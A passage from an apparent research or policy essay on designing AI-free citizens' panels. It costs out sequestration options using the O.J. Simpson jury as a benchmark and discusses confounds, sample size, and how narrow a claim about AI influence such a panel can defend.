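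The table's estimates use a lower rate of $7,500 a day and an upper rate of $11,500, and assume that costs rise in proportion to the number of people. The original Simpson panel had 24 people, so these rates come to about $313 and $478 per person per day. By the end of April, deputies accounted for 57% of the jury's cost, so supervising members for 10 hours a day should cost about 24% of the full rate (0.57 × 10/24). Lunch adds $12 when members live at home. The estimates for all three options exclude the meeting venue, the facilitators and members' pay. Money Digest's inflation figures imply that early-2024 prices were about 1.9 times those of 1995.

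| Option | Cost in 1995 dollars | Cost in early-2024 dollars | What remains open |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Residence throughout | $300,000–460,000 | $570,000–870,000 | Earlier exposure, staff, briefing papers and talk among members; few people can leave home for 20 days |
| Supervised days, nights at home | $83,000–121,000 | $160,000–230,000 | The same kinds of influence, plus about 120 waking hours at home per member |
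| Ban on trust | $12,000 | $22,000 | All of the above, plus use during breaks and breaches that nobody reports |

The estimates for residence are probably too high for an ordinary panel, because few panels would need a team of deputies. The Christian Science Monitor's *Dollars and Sense of the Simpson Trial* reports that up to eight deputies guarded the jury around the clock. CBS 58's *County Spent Nearly $32,000 on Heaggan-Brown Jury Sequestration* describes a more typical case, a 10-day trial in Milwaukee where the hotel, meals, transport and weekend activities cost about $160 per person per day, before the wages of the four deputies. At that rate, housing 48 members and six staff for 20 days would cost about $173,000 plus wages. However, the Simpson panel lost members during the trial, so its true cost per person was higher than the table assumes.

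At the Simpson rates, residence costs roughly $220,000 to $340,000 more than supervised days, in 1995 dollars. This lets the organisers control about six waking hours of each member's evening, at $38 to $59 an hour. That would be poor value if members mostly watch television and talk to their families, but it might be worthwhile if the question is in the news every night or someone is trying to influence the members.

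The schedule may matter more than whether members stay in a hotel. If the panel met for the same 20 days over ten consecutive weekends, as many assemblies do, each member would spend about 840 waking hours away from it between the first session and the last, compared with 120 if the days were consecutive. But weekend meetings are easier for people with jobs and leave time for the reflection that Involve's standards require.

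Supervising members during the day seems the best choice for most questions, if members borrow basic phones and keep diaries. An AI ban that members are trusted to follow would suit a trial run in which the organisers mainly want to find out how often members encounter AI.

### Isolation as a rival explanation

If an AI-free panel living in a hotel rejects a policy, and an AI-assisted panel whose members go home each night supports it, the difference may be due to AI, the hotel stay, or both.

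One possible reason is stress. James Levine, a criminal justice scholar, told the Los Angeles Times in 1995 that stressed jurors might take it out on one side or give in just to end the trial. But a 2003 review quoted in The Jury Expert concluded that stress doesn't always harm judgment and that narrower attention isn't necessarily bad for decisions. The objection would still hold if stress made the isolated panel think more clearly, because its conclusions would then differ from the other panel's for a reason unrelated to AI.

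Isolated members may also rush to finish. According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), a jury consultant who helped Simpson's lawyers thought more comfort would stop jurors from rushing their deliberations to get home. A panel can largely remove this incentive by fixing the closing date in advance and paying everyone until then, so that agreeing early doesn't end anyone's stay. Jury experience may not transfer closely to panels, however. *A Deliberative Democrat in the Jury Room*, written by a juror who had worked on citizens' panels, notes that jurors face a different pressure to decide and have no outside facilitator to help them.

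Living together can change a discussion even when nobody is unhappy. DemocracyNext recommends a shared hotel because friendships help members to deliberate. Members may listen more carefully to people they like, or hesitate to contradict them. Both effects are weaker in a panel whose members go home each night.

Panelists may also drop out. The Simpson jury lost eight of its 24 members in about 135 days. At the same rate, a panel of 48 would lose only two or three in 20 days. A bigger problem is likely to be that parents, carers and people who can't leave their jobs decline to join. If only the AI-free panel requires 20 nights away, its members will differ from those of the panel it is meant to match.

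The best reply is to house both panels alike. Organisers would recruit people willing to accept either assignment, then randomly divide them between two similar hotels with the same timetable, staffing and phone rules. The assisted panel would use only the AI system that the organisers supplied. Stress, friendship and recruitment would then affect both panels about equally, apart from any changes the AI caused.

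Housing both panels would double the cost of residence, to between $1.1 million and $1.7 million in early-2024 dollars. The comparison would also measure AI's effect only on people living in hotels. If tired or lonely members rely more on an AI assistant, the comparison would exaggerate AI's effect on people who live at home.

Four panels, two in hotels and two at home, could separate the effect of AI from that of the hotel if one panel in each pair had access to AI. Suppose support for a policy is 48% in the hotel without AI, 55% in the hotel with AI, 53% at home without AI and 60% at home with it. AI raises support by 7 points in both places, and the hotel lowers it by 5. Comparing only the AI-free hotel panel with the AI-assisted home panel would overstate the effect of AI as 12 points.

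But panels of 48 are too small to measure such differences reliably. Even if members never influenced one another, the difference would have to be about 29 percentage points for two panels of that size to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 7-point difference with the same reliability would take around 800 people with AI and 800 without, or about 17 panels of each kind. Early opinion surveys could halve that number, but members' influence on one another would raise it.

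This is a strong reason to prefer cheaper panels. The budget for supervising two resident panels would cover about seven panels supervised only during the day, although the added costs of venues, facilitators and members' pay would reduce that advantage. Unless evening exposure is very influential, researchers would probably learn more from the extra panels than from the extra isolation.

### Strict isolation, measured exposure and a narrower claim

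Nobody appears to have made the case for strictly isolating an AI-free panel, but the debate about juries suggests what supporters would argue. Looser arrangements depend on members noticing and reporting AI influence, and the writing-assistant experiments suggest that people often don't notice it. Keeping members in residence also makes the panel's independence easier for outsiders to believe, because a government that disliked the panel's conclusions could not easily blame a chatbot that members had used at home.

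A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1994) argued that full sequestration shows disrespect for jurors, and pointed out that nobody proposes sequestering judges, even when they decide a case alone. This objection is stronger for an AI-free panel, because the organisers want to know what people think when they reason for themselves, yet would be treating them as unable to manage their own reading. Twenty days of strict isolation also can't undo years of earlier exposure to AI.

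Supporters of partial isolation would accept some exposure to AI in return for a more representative panel, and would try to measure the exposure they can't prevent. Researchers could then check whether more exposed members or groups reach different conclusions. The main weakness of this approach is that it relies largely on members to report their own exposure. People who report heavy AI use may also differ from others in age, work or politics, so a correlation between exposure and opinion wouldn't prove that AI changed anyone's mind. Randomly assigning some groups to stop using AI earlier than others would give better evidence.

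A third view is that organisers can prevent AI from assisting a panel but can't remove its influence on the members. They can show that no AI system drafted the papers, summarised the discussion or answered members' questions in the room, but not what the members would have believed in a world without AI. On this view, the panel's report should claim only that people reached its conclusions without AI help. This claim is compatible with either degree of isolation, and it seems to be the most that any AI-free panel could defend.

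The courts accepted a similar limit in *Irvin v. Dowd*, under which jurors may already know about a case if they can set aside their opinions of it.

The comparison is imperfect, because a juror's verdict is fair only if the juror keeps a promise to set the earlier opinion aside, and the research gives good reason to doubt that jurors do. An AI-free panel doesn't depend on such a promise. But if most members arrive with an opinion absorbed from the same popular assistant, the AI-free and AI-assisted panels may agree for that reason alone. Organisers should therefore publish members' earlier AI use and opening opinions alongside the conclusions, so that readers don't take agreement between the panels as proof that AI had no effect.
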